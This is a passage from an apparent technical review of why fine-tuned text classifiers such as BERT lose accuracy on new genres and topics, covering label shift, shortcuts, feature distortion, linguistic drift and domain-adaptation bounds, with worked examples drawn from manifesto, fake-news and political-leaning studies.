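These margins are too narrow if the texts aren't independent. Sentences from one manifesto have the same authors and usually the same coder, so a classifier that gets one wrong is more likely to get others wrong too. If each manifesto contributes m sentences and the errors within it have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent errors. If the 27,764 later English sentences came from 50 manifestos, about 555 from each, and ρ were only 0.01, the variance would be 6.5 times as large. The sentences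 would then give only as much precision as about 4,200 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 0.3 points to 0.7. Resampling whole manifestos, instead of sentences, when estimating the margin of error allows for this.

Koh and colleagues found signs that BERT's errors on Yelp reviews cluster by reviewer. The model predicted the star rating correctly 71.5% of the time on average, but only 56.0% of the time for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. The test set had 25 reviews per reviewer, so chance would have put the tenth percentile at 60.1% even if everyone's reviews were equally hard to classify. That accounts for most of the gap, but the rest suggests that some people's reviews are harder than others.

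Clustering can also inflate the in-distribution score, as it may have done with the random split of the manifestos. Assigning whole documents to either the training set or the test set would avoid this. The effect may be negligible for some kinds of text. On Yelp, BERT scored 70.9% on new reviews by people whose other reviews were in the training data, and 71.5% on reviews by people who had none there. But neighbouring statements in a manifesto probably have more in common than two reviews by one person, so the Yelp result may not apply to manifestos.

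Fine-tuning adds another source of variation, the random seed. It determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the added layer, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different classifiers. The differences are often larger on target data. When Koh and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned DistilBERT to detect toxic comments, the standard deviation across runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for accuracy on the worst-served group. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar result for BERT. Models with different seeds scored alike on MNLI, a large inference data set, but varied widely on HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on superficial cues.

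The standard error of a single model's score doesn't include the variation between random seeds. Aßenmacher and colleagues report one score per model and test set, so a different seed might have changed which of BERT and DistilBERT scored higher.

### The accuracy line

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image classifiers and plotted each one's accuracy on target data against its accuracy on source data. For many pairs of data sets, the models fell close to a straight line. When classifiers of satellite photographs were tested on photographs from later years, in-distribution accuracy explained 98% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more source data generally moved it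 along the same line.

The line is straightest after a transformation called the probit, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues give a simple model that might explain the straight line. In it, the examples of two categories form two round clouds of points, and each classifier separates them with a flat boundary halfway between. The probit of a classifier's accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If a shift multiplies every such distance by α and the spread by γ, it multiplies the probit of every classifier's accuracy by α/γ, so all the classifiers lie on a line with that slope. In the full model, the shift also moves the clouds in a random direction, which has little effect when the data have many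 dimensions.

The table shows what happens with a slope of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues used in a simulation.

| In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy on the line | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 64.3% | 5.7 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 |

The drops differ by a factor of two even though all three models follow the same trend. Effective robustness corrects for this by measuring how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy is above the trend line. A model that scores 90% on the source data and 85% on the target data has an effective robustness of 3.5 points. The model in the last row has a smaller drop but no effective robustness.

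The line does not always exist. Models that detected tumours in tissue images with about 95% accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Pretraining raised accuracy on both source and target data, but the pretrained models stayed on the same line as the others for the satellite photographs and formed a different line for wildlife photographs.

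Similarly, BERT's higher accuracy on speeches could simply reflect its higher accuracy on manifestos. The published results cover only three models on the speeches, too few to establish a line relating the two accuracies.

### Does the line hold for language tasks?

Yang and colleagues plotted the same relation for their fine-tuned language models and found it roughly linear on most of the eight tasks. The relation was clear on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, and on QNLI, where it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. It was very weak on MRPC and QQP, where the model decides whether two texts mean the same thing.

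In the scores Yang and colleagues published for 19 models, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores is about 0.6 on MRPC and 0.7 on QQP, compared with 0.9 on STS-B. The relation on MRPC is therefore positive, although they describe it as inverse. Part of the weakness on QQP may come from the choice of models, whose in-distribution scores all lie within two points of each other, which makes a trend hard to detect.

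With a correlation of 0.6, predictions about individual models can still be far off. On MRPC, T5-small scored 89.1 on the source data and 71.6 on the outside data, while ELECTRA-base scored 91.1 and 59.5. Anyone who chose ELECTRA-base for its higher source score would have had the model that did 12 points worse on the outside data.

Teney and colleagues argue that inverse relations between accuracy on the source data and accuracy elsewhere do occur in real data. A model can gain the first and lose the second by relying more heavily on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the source data but not in the task at large. They suggest that the severity of the shift matters, and contrast a task whose source data contain known shortcuts with question-answering experiments that used milder shifts and found a positive correlation.

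If effective robustness were a general property of a model, a model that beat expectations on one outside test set should tend to beat them on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea with two families of larger language models, OPT and OLMo2. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 examples of natural language inference, from either MNLI or a similar data set called SNLI. They removed examples labelled "neutral", which left two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

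One study tested each model at intervals during fine-tuning, both on held-out source data and on seven outside test sets. It predicted each outside score from the score on the source data, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The remainder showed whether the model did better or worse on that test set than its accuracy on the source data implied. The study then calculated the correlation between these remainders for each pair of outside test sets, which gives a partial correlation.

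Scores on different outside test sets showed no general pattern of correlation. Two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. The scores also varied widely between test sets. The version of OPT with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 96.1% on SNLI, 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. Its score therefore dropped by about 10 points on MNLI and 46 on PAWS.

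The result may not fully apply to classifiers like those trained on manifestos. Boglioni and colleagues used far fewer training examples, and they compared stages of the same training runs, whereas Miller and colleagues mostly compared separately trained models. Three of the seven outside test sets were also deliberately adversarial. But the result is a good reason not to infer a classifier's performance on speeches from its performance on another genre, such as news articles. Labelling a sample of the speeches is more dependable than using methods that estimate accuracy without labels.

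## Why does accuracy fall?

Labelling a sample of the target data shows how much accuracy a classifier has lost, but finding out why takes further tests. The mix of categories may have changed, or the classifier may have relied on shortcuts that no longer work. Fine-tuning may have damaged what the encoder learned in pretraining. The new texts may also differ in their words, grammar and meanings. These causes often act together. There is good evidence that a changed mix of categories and reliance on shortcuts can each substantially reduce accuracy. The evidence that fine-tuning damages the encoder comes mostly from studies of images and looks weaker for text.

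### A different mix of categories

Suppose a shop's classifier has a recall of 0.9 on praise and 0.6 on complaints. When 80% of the messages are praise, its accuracy is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

When half of them are praise, its accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

The classifier loses nine points only because more of the messages are now complaints, the category it recognises badly. The texts themselves have not changed, and it recognises each category as well as before. The same thing happened to DistilBERT on the New Zealand speeches. If complaints had become rarer, the classifier's accuracy would have risen.

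In this example, as complaints become more common, the precision of the classifier's "complaint" labels rises from 0.60 to 0.86, while the precision of its "praise" labels falls from 0.90 to 0.69. These two effects almost cancel out, so macro-F1 falls only from 0.750 to 0.744.

Reweighting can correct for a new mix without retraining the classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a category given a text is proportional to the category's share of all texts, multiplied by the probability of that text within the category. If only the shares have changed, one can divide out the old share and multiply by the new one:

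new P(k | text) ∝ old P(k | text) × (new share of k) / (old share of k).

For example, a classifier might assign a message a 70% probability of being praise. With the shares above, the adjusted score is 0.7 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.44 for praise and 0.3 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.75 for complaint. Rescaled to add up to one, these scores become 37% and 63%, so the corrected label is "complaint".

Researchers can estimate the new shares from a small labelled sample or from the classifier's own predictions. This classifier labels 90% of praise and 40% of complaints as praise. If it labels 65% of the new messages as praise, the true share of praise, p, must satisfy 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.65, which gives p = 0.5. With more categories, the same reasoning gives a set of equations to solve together.

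All of this assumes that the texts within each category are the same as before. If customers started to complain in unfamiliar ways and recall on complaints fell to 0.4, the classifier would label 75% of an evenly mixed set as praise. The equation would then correct the share of praise only to 70%, when the true share is 50%. The assumption is doubtful when the genre changes, because a speech about welfare reads differently from a manifesto statement about welfare.

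The classifier's probabilities also have to be accurate, and those of fine-tuned models often are not. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) compared the probabilities that RoBERTa gave its predictions with how often those predictions were right. On a small inference data set, the average gap was 21 percentage points. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities cut the gap to 5 points.

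Even a perfect correction may not bring accuracy back to 0.84, because an even mix is harder to classify. Labelling every message "praise" would be right 80% of the time with the old mix but only 50% with the new one.

### Shortcuts

A classifier can also fail because it learned to recognise something other than what its labels were meant to describe. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) investigates a popular collection of real and fake news on which classifiers routinely reach an F1 above 0.98. The 21,417 real articles all came from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so any clue to the publisher helps predict the label. A classifier given only each article's subject heading achieved a perfect score, because real and fake articles never share a heading.

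Verma removed the headings, the name Reuters and thousands of duplicate articles, but logistic regression on TF-IDF values still reached an F1 of 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights lowered it only to 0.926. Many of the strongest clues came from house style, such as "said" and the names of weekdays for Reuters, and "video" and "featured image" for the fake outlets. The two groups differ so much in style that deleting words can't remove the shortcut.

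To measure the effect of a change in topic, Verma trained classifiers on political news from Reuters and on fake articles under three headings, then tested them on world news from Reuters and on fake articles under three other headings. The table shows the results for the best of four linear classifiers and for a fine-tuned DistilBERT, alongside those from a random split.

| Score | Linear: random split | Linear: new topics | DistilBERT: random split | DistilBERT: new topics |
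| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 for "fake" | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
| F1 with the best cutoff | 0.992 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.802 |
| F1 with the original mix | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.689 |
| Average precision | 1.000 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| ROC-AUC | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

DistilBERT outperformed the other classifier on the random split but did much worse than it on new topics, where it labelled about 77% of the real articles as fake. Its validation F1 of 0.9995 did not predict this failure, because the validation articles covered the same topics as the training articles.

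Some of the fall in F1 comes from label shift, since fake articles made up 46% of the random test set but only 12% of the one with new topics. Verma separated this effect from a loss of ability to tell real articles from fake ones. He found the cutoff that gave the highest F1, in case the model still ranked the articles well but used the wrong cutoff. He also discarded real articles at random until 46% of the test set was fake again. This restored most of the linear model's F1, but DistilBERT's rose only to 0.689, compared with the 0.631 that labelling every article "fake" would have scored.

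Average precision needs no cutoff because it is calculated from the model's ranking of articles from most to least likely to be fake. For each fake article, it takes the share of fakes among the articles ranked at or above it, then averages those shares. On new topics, it fell by 12.9 points for DistilBERT and 5.2 for the linear model. The proportion of fake articles affects these figures, although Verma treats them as unaffected, because a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the second.

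Unlike average precision, ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of fake articles, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article ranks above a randomly chosen real one. It fell by 3.5 points for DistilBERT and 1.2 for the linear model. DistilBERT therefore lost more of its ability to separate fake articles from real ones, although average precision exaggerates both losses. Verma also repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds. DistilBERT's average precision on new topics varied a lot (mean 0.861, standard deviation 0.057), but even the best run scored below the linear model.

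According to Verma, the stronger model does worse because the training data contain no fake articles in Reuters's style and no real ones in the style of the other outlets. A rule based on style would fit such data as well as a rule based on truth, and style is easier to learn. A more powerful model learns the style more exactly, so it loses more accuracy when the style changes.

This is plausible, but the comparison was uneven because DistilBERT received the articles' punctuation and digits, while the linear model received only letters. Punctuation is part of house style too, so it may have given DistilBERT another shortcut, although Verma argues that the extra information could only have helped it. The experiment also tested only one pretrained model, a compressed one, and Verma fine-tuned it without searching for better settings.

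In a final test, Verma trained the models on the whole collection and applied them to LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Their ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and all were less accurate than labelling every statement "real". The statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so the change of format may have contributed to the low scores. The labels also differ in meaning, since PolitiFact judged each claim, whereas the news collection labels an article by its publisher.

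Some shifts don't expose a shortcut. When Verma trained DistilBERT on earlier articles and tested it on later ones, its F1 was still 0.992, presumably because the publishers had kept their house styles.

Wrong labels in the training data can make a shortcut more harmful. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained more than 400 classifiers on satellite photographs in which the region helped to predict the label, and corrupted many of the labels. Among models that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. Models with higher source accuracy had higher target accuracy when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the models had fitted every label. Text collections contain wrong labels too, so this is a reason to be wary of fine-tuning a model until it fits every training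 label.

### Does fine-tuning damage the encoder?

Pretraining gives an encoder useful features for many kinds of text, but fine-tuning adjusts them using the source data alone. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) proved that this can make a model worse on target data, even if its pretrained features were perfect.

A tiny model shows how accuracy can fall. Suppose each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained encoder computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The added layer multiplies this feature by a weight v, so v = 2 would give the right answer for every input. In the source data, however, x₂ is always zero.

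1. Fine-tuning starts with an arbitrary v, say 0, so the first predictions are wrong.
2. Training changes v and b₁ together to reduce the error. It leaves b₂ at 1, because b₂ has no effect on the output when x₂ is zero.
3. Training stops when v × b₁ = 2, since every source prediction is then correct. If it takes very small steps, it stops at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.6.
4. For a target input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model now outputs v × b₂ = 1.25 instead of 2.

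Training has changed the encoder for the kind of input in the source data but not for the other kind, so no single v suits both. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Freezing the encoder would have prevented it, because training would then have raised v to 2 and the model would have been right everywhere. Training only the added layer is called linear probing.

They propose training the added layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, v would already be 2 when fine-tuning began, so there would be no error left to correct and b₁ would not change. The proofs cover only linear encoders, though these can have many features. They also assume that the pretrained features are good and that the target data differ from the source data in directions the source data never cover.

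Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten image shifts. Tomihari and Sato later made the same comparison on text. They trained RoBERTa on 3,000 Amazon reviews, each labelled with one of three sentiments, then tested it on three other sentiment collections, including tweets and film reviews. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Part of the model trained | Images: source | Images: target | Reviews: source | Other sentiment text: target |
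| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 83.0 | 49.8 |
| Whole model | 85.1 | 59.3 | 88.7 | 56.4 |
| Added layer first, then whole model | 85.7 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 57.1 |

On the image shifts, fine-tuning the whole model gave source accuracy 2 points higher than linear probing, but target accuracy 7 points lower. Linear probing did better on eight of the ten target sets. The other two were close imitations of the source data, where the theory predicts that fine-tuning does little harm.

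On text, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on all three target sets. Training the added layer first gained another 0.7 points on average, less than the variation between random seeds, even though it reduced how far the encoder's vectors moved during training by a factor of seven to ten. If this movement had been a major cause of the loss on the target sets, reducing it that much should have helped more.

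One possible reason for the difference is that the theory assumes the model has good features before fine-tuning. BERT's marker vector is a poor summary of a text at that stage, and RoBERTa's probably is too, so freezing the encoder preserves features that are of little use for classification.

Other image studies also conflict with Kumar and colleagues' findings. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of adapting a model. Accuracy on target images was lowest with linear probing (61%) and highest with full fine-tuning (73%). *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) reports that full fine-tuning is usually more accurate when there is plenty of training data, but that linear probing can be more accurate when there is little, especially on target data. Feature distortion therefore seems to depend on the model and the data.

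Fine-tuning could distort a text classifier's word vectors, because it adjusts the vectors of words that appear in the source data and leaves those of absent words unchanged. Calderon and colleagues froze the word vectors while fine-tuning the rest of the model. Scores on new domains rose by about 0.5 points for sentiment and 0.2 for inference, with no loss on the source domain, so this distortion, if real, is small.

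There is clearer evidence that fine-tuning makes a text encoder lose general information. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge the sentiment of short film reviews. At intervals during training, they tested how well a simple classifier could use the model's vectors to tell a sentence's length, or whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The classifier got worse at both as the model's accuracy on sentiment rose. Longer reviews from another site also became harder to distinguish from the training data. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the lost information made the model worse at judging the sentiment of the longer reviews, and it may not have, since sentiment rarely depends on length.

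### Does the advantage of pretraining wear off?

Effective robustness is how far a model's target accuracy is above the trend line. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image models and measured their effective robustness after every pass through the training data. It rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then shrank. By the end of training it had vanished on a test set that closely imitated the source data, though some remained on two sets of more unusual images. Models that started from random parameters never had a significant amount.

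Accuracy on both source and target data kept rising during fine-tuning, but effective robustness shrank because the target gains were smaller than the trend predicted. Distortion of the encoder can't fully explain this loss. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, had high effective robustness before any training on the task but none after linear probing, which leaves the encoder unchanged.

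Andreassen and colleagues tested only image models, but Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern for text in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They compared more than 350 models that answer questions about a passage, using questions about Wikipedia articles as source data and 15 other collections as target data. Models that received only instructions, or a few examples in the prompt, did better on the target data than fully fine-tuned models with similar source scores. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over ten points higher on the source data than the best model that learned from examples in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on the target data. Fine-tuning GPT-type models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 also lowered their effective robustness.

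Methods that froze most of the parameters and trained only a few were no more robust than full fine-tuning. This again suggests that accuracy falls less because the encoder changes than because of what the model learns from the source data. Some of what it learns, such as how the question writers tended to phrase their questions, raises its score on the source data but does not help on other collections. However, question answering differs from classifying text, and none of these results measures how quickly effective robustness disappears in a classifier like those trained on manifestos.

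### Different words, grammar and meanings

A classifier may also make more mistakes just because the new texts are less familiar. In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) divided the differences between training texts and new texts into three kinds and proposed a way to measure each one.

**Vocabulary drift** is a change in how often content words occur, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" mean nearly the same thing, but a classifier trained on the first kind of sentence may have seen few beagles. For a text with n content words, the measure is

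−(1/n) Σ log P(w),

where P(w) is the word's share of all content words in the source data. If a text contains two content words, one with a share of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000, its drift is (4.6 + 9.2)/2 = 6.9. Rarer words give a higher value.

**Structural drift** is a change in grammar. "The student ate the sandwich" and "A sandwich was eaten by a student" use the same content words in different structures. Chang and colleagues measured structural drift by replacing each word with its part of speech and calculating how predictable each part of speech was from the previous four, given the patterns in the source data.

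**Semantic drift** is a change in a word's meaning. For example, "sick" in "That salamander is sick!" could mean ill or very cool. The measure compares each content word's vector with the same word's vectors in the source data, using a RoBERTa model that has not been fine-tuned. RoBERTa calculates a word's vector from its context, so the two uses of "sick" should have different vectors.

Chang and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict from these three measures whether a fine-tuned RoBERTa would label a text correctly. They trained it only on labelled source data and used it to estimate RoBERTa's accuracy on target data. The table compares the errors in these estimates with the errors from assuming that accuracy would not change.

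| Shift | Average change in accuracy | Error compared with assuming no change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, new product category | −1.0 points | 52% |
| Sentiment, later years | −0.2 points | 85% |
| Inference, new source of text | −1.8 points | 81% |

The measures almost halved the error for product categories but helped less with the other two shifts. There was also little loss to predict, because accuracy often rose on the new data and any drops were small.

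The measures were much worse at predicting which texts the model would mislabel. Given one text the model labelled correctly and one it didn't, they identified the mislabelled text 60% of the time for sentiment and 53% for inference, compared with 50% for guessing. Unfamiliar words and grammar therefore explain only a small part of why a model gets one text right and another wrong.

Distances between texts inside the fine-tuned model did better at this, at 82% to 83% for sentiment and 68% for inference on new data. They could help someone choose which texts to check by hand, but they estimated overall accuracy poorly. For later years, their error was more than twice the error from assuming no change.

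All three measures capture changes in the texts, not in how people label them. If new coders started labelling statements about school meals as welfare instead of education, none of the measures would change.

### A limit on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error on target data. It brings together changes in the texts and changes in the labels:

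target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The source error is the share of source texts that the classifier gets wrong. The other two terms depend on H, the set of all classifiers possible with the chosen type of model.

The term ½d measures how different the source and target texts are by how often such classifiers disagree on each. Two classifiers in H may disagree more often on one set of texts than on the other, and ½d is the largest difference between the two disagreement rates over all possible pairs.

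The term λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H could achieve. It is small when one rule works for both kinds of text, and large when the labels contain many mistakes or when the same text needs different labels in the source and target, as can happen when coders in two countries have different habits.

To prove the limit, let h be the trained classifier and h* the one with the lowest total error. Whenever h is wrong about a target text, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus their rate of disagreement on target texts. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on source texts. On source texts, they disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the limit.

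Under the formula, a low source error does not guarantee a low target error if either of the other terms is large. Making the source and target texts look more alike cannot help if their labels conflict.

This limit seldom predicts the actual loss, because ½d depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H, and a flexible model such as BERT could become a great many classifiers. Suppose one of them could tell manifesto statements from speeches 90% of the time, which seems likely given how much longer the speeches are. Then one classifier could label everything "economy", while another labels apparent manifesto statements "economy" and apparent speeches "welfare". These two would disagree on 10% of the manifesto statements and 90% of the speeches, so ½d is at least 0.8. DistilBERT's error on manifestos was 31.3%, so the limit on its error for speeches is at least 111%, while its actual error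 was 43%.

The other difficulty is λ. Estimating it requires labelled target data, and anyone who has those can measure the classifier's target error directly.

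## How much is lost when the genre or topic changes?

A classifier applied to a new genre or topic may do as well as before, or barely better than guessing. In natural language inference, BERT did slightly better on letters than on the telephone transcripts it was trained on, but its score for recognising political leaning almost halved on unfamiliar collections. The loss depends largely on whether the clues learned in training still indicate the right label in the new texts, though the mix of labels and the variety of the training data also matter.

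### Genre, topic and style

A text's topic is its subject, such as health or sport, and its genre is the kind of text it is, such as a speech, a manifesto, a review or a news report. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2024) defines genre by a text's function, its author's purpose and its form. Writing style is part of genre, but it also varies within a genre. For example, one film review may be formal and another full of slang.

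Most experiments change more than one of these because researchers usually compare existing collections. Two collections of film reviews share a topic and a genre, but one may contain critics' one-line verdicts and the other long posts by the public. Collections also tend to differ in their annotators and instructions. The move from manifestos to speeches also changed several things at once.

Style is the easiest of the three to change alone, because researchers can edit existing texts. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) describes tests on sentence pairs altered with slang, emoji and noise. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model used without fine-tuning, lost 4.9 points when emoji replaced words in pairs based on image captions, but only 0.2 points on pairs from a wider range of genres. According to the paper, the loss was larger on captions because replacing a single word in one can matter a great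 deal.

### Small losses in an early benchmark

In 2020, it was unclear whether BERT's high scores would carry over to new kinds of text. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested thirteen models on seven data sets. They split some data sets by recorded details, such as a restaurant's cuisine, and paired others with a similar data set. The models ranged from those based on word counts to pretrained transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa.

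The table shows accuracy for models trained on film reviews by members of the public on IMDb and tested on short reviews by critics. The LSTM is a network that processes words in order, and the ConvNet detects short patterns of words. Both started from ready-made word vectors.

| Model | Public's reviews | Critics' reviews | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | 85.9 | 78.3 | 7.6 |
| LSTM | 89.9 | 63.7 | 26.2 |
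| ConvNet | 91.0 | 83.0 | 8.0 |
| BERT base | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.2 |
| RoBERTa large | 94.3 | 91.0 | 3.3 |

The ConvNet was almost as accurate as BERT on the source data but lost nearly twice as much accuracy on the critics' reviews, so BERT's advantage there did not come only from higher source accuracy. The critics' reviews were also no harder for BERT than the source data, since it scored 91.9% when trained on them.

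Other shifts reduce accuracy even less. A BERT model trained on inference examples from telephone transcripts scored 81.4% on other telephone examples, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. When models were trained on restaurant reviews for one cuisine and tested on another, BERT lost an average of 0.8 points and a word-count model lost 2.5, across all twelve pairings of American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food.

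The benchmark also contained larger losses. After BERT was trained on news headlines, its ratings of how similar two sentences are had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings for headlines, but only 0.70 for other sentences from the news. A model trained on those other sentences reached 0.79, so about half of the fall came from their being harder. In a reading test, BERT lost 6.6 points when it moved from CNN articles to the Daily Mail but gained 3.6 in the other direction. In both cases it scored only about 1.5 points below a model trained on the target outlet, so most of the apparent loss and gain came from the Daily Mail questions being harder.

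### The same genres on a new topic

Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, designed an experiment to isolate the effect of topic. Their classifiers sorted texts into six genres: opinion articles, instructions, news reports, personal blogs, encyclopedia articles and product reviews. A separate program scored each text on 25 topics it had derived from a large collection of British web pages.

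For each topic, they built two training sets of equal size. The on-topic set contained the texts in each genre that scored highest for the topic, and the off-topic set contained those that scored lowest. They trained a classifier on each set and tested both on the same new on-topic texts. The difference between the two results is the target drop, and the difficulty of the topic cannot explain it because both classifiers faced the same texts. Every set had equal numbers of texts from each genre, which rules out label shift.

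The table gives the average F1 over the 25 topics.

| Model | Training texts per genre | On-topic training | Off-topic training | Loss | Recovered with synthetic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT large | 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 29.6 | 5.3 |
| BERT large | 100 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 29.3 | 3.2 |
| BERT large | 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 16.3 | 3.1 |
| RoBERTa large | 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 24.9 | 6.0 |
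| RoBERTa large | 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 29.8 | 3.9 |
| RoBERTa large | 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 16.1 | 2.9 |

Roussinov and Sharoff describe the average loss with 1,000 texts per genre as about 20 points, but the average calculated from their own scores is 16. With that much training data, the loss varied widely by topic. RoBERTa lost 2 points on geography, 33 on one of two political topics and 34 on software. Roussinov and Sharoff found no clear pattern in which topics had larger losses.

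The general cause is probably a shortcut, such as treating "hurricane" as a sign of advice because many advice pages in the training set are about hurricanes. Each genre in this experiment also came from a single source, such as Wikipedia or Amazon, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the source as well as the genre. Roussinov and Sharoff removed digits and punctuation to limit this, but words and phrasing could still reveal the source.

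To reduce the loss, they generated synthetic texts on the missing topic:

1. They fine-tuned a separate text generator for each genre, using the off-topic training texts. Each generator learned to write a text from ten of its keywords.
2. They extracted keywords from on-topic texts, without using their genre labels.
3. Each generator wrote texts in its own genre from those keywords.
4. They added the results to the training set, usually one synthetic text for each real one.

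Adding synthetic texts with the topic keywords recovered between a ninth and a quarter of the loss. Synthetic texts without the keywords did not help, so the benefit came from the topic and not from having more text. With 1,000 texts per genre, RoBERTa's F1 rose from 62.3 to 79.1 on software but fell on 8 of the 25 topics.

Synthetic text can match a new style as well as a new topic. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier of harmful text that trailed an existing system on out-of-distribution text. It caught up after its developers added synthetic examples in a matching style and recalibrated its probabilities. However, they chose their best model using the same test set, so the improvement may be overstated.

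Larger models had the same difficulty when they learned from examples in a prompt. Roussinov and Sharoff gave ChatGPT five examples of each of two genres and asked it to classify another text. It was right 83% of the time with on-topic examples and 42% with off-topic ones. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 72 trials, 42% is not reliably different from that. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina later repeated the experiment with 250 test texts per model. The last column shows the effect of telling the model to focus on features such as tone and purpose and to ignore the topic.

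| Model | On-topic examples | Off-topic examples | Off-topic, with detailed instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2% | 60.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 82.0% |

BERT, fine-tuned on the same few off-topic examples, scored 64.4%. The prompts did not name the two genres, so the models had to infer the difference from the examples. Asking whether a text was a review or a news report would have made the test easier and more realistic for most users. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

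### Political leaning in unfamiliar collections

In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) gathered twelve English-language collections of American political text, labelled left, right and sometimes centre. The collections included news articles, tweets, party platforms, podcast episode descriptions and statements written by GPT-4.

Their leave-one-in test trained a model on one collection and tested it on that collection and all the others. Their leave-one-out test trained a model on nine collections and tested it on a tenth one. They excluded two collections from this test because their articles overlapped with those in another collection. The table gives average F1 scores, which for the leave-one-in test include only models trained on the seven collections with all three labels. DeBERTa is a newer encoder than RoBERTa, and POLITICS is a version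 of RoBERTa with extra pretraining on political news.

| Model | Trained on one: same collection | Trained on one: other collections | Trained on nine: same collections | Trained on nine: the one left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 71.3 | 37.9 | 75.9 | 49.4 |
| RoBERTa | 74.6 | 36.1 | 79.7 | 52.1 |
| DeBERTa | 73.5 | 38.9 | 74.3 | 52.6 |
| POLITICS | 81.1 | 46.4 | 83.2 | 60.8 |

Training on nine collections raised every model's score on unfamiliar collections by 11 to 16 points, but the models still scored more than 20 points lower on those than on the collections they were trained on. These models used up to 2,000 texts from each collection. With 10,000 texts from each and better settings, a larger version of DeBERTa scored 75.4 on the collections used for training and 66.2 on the one left out.

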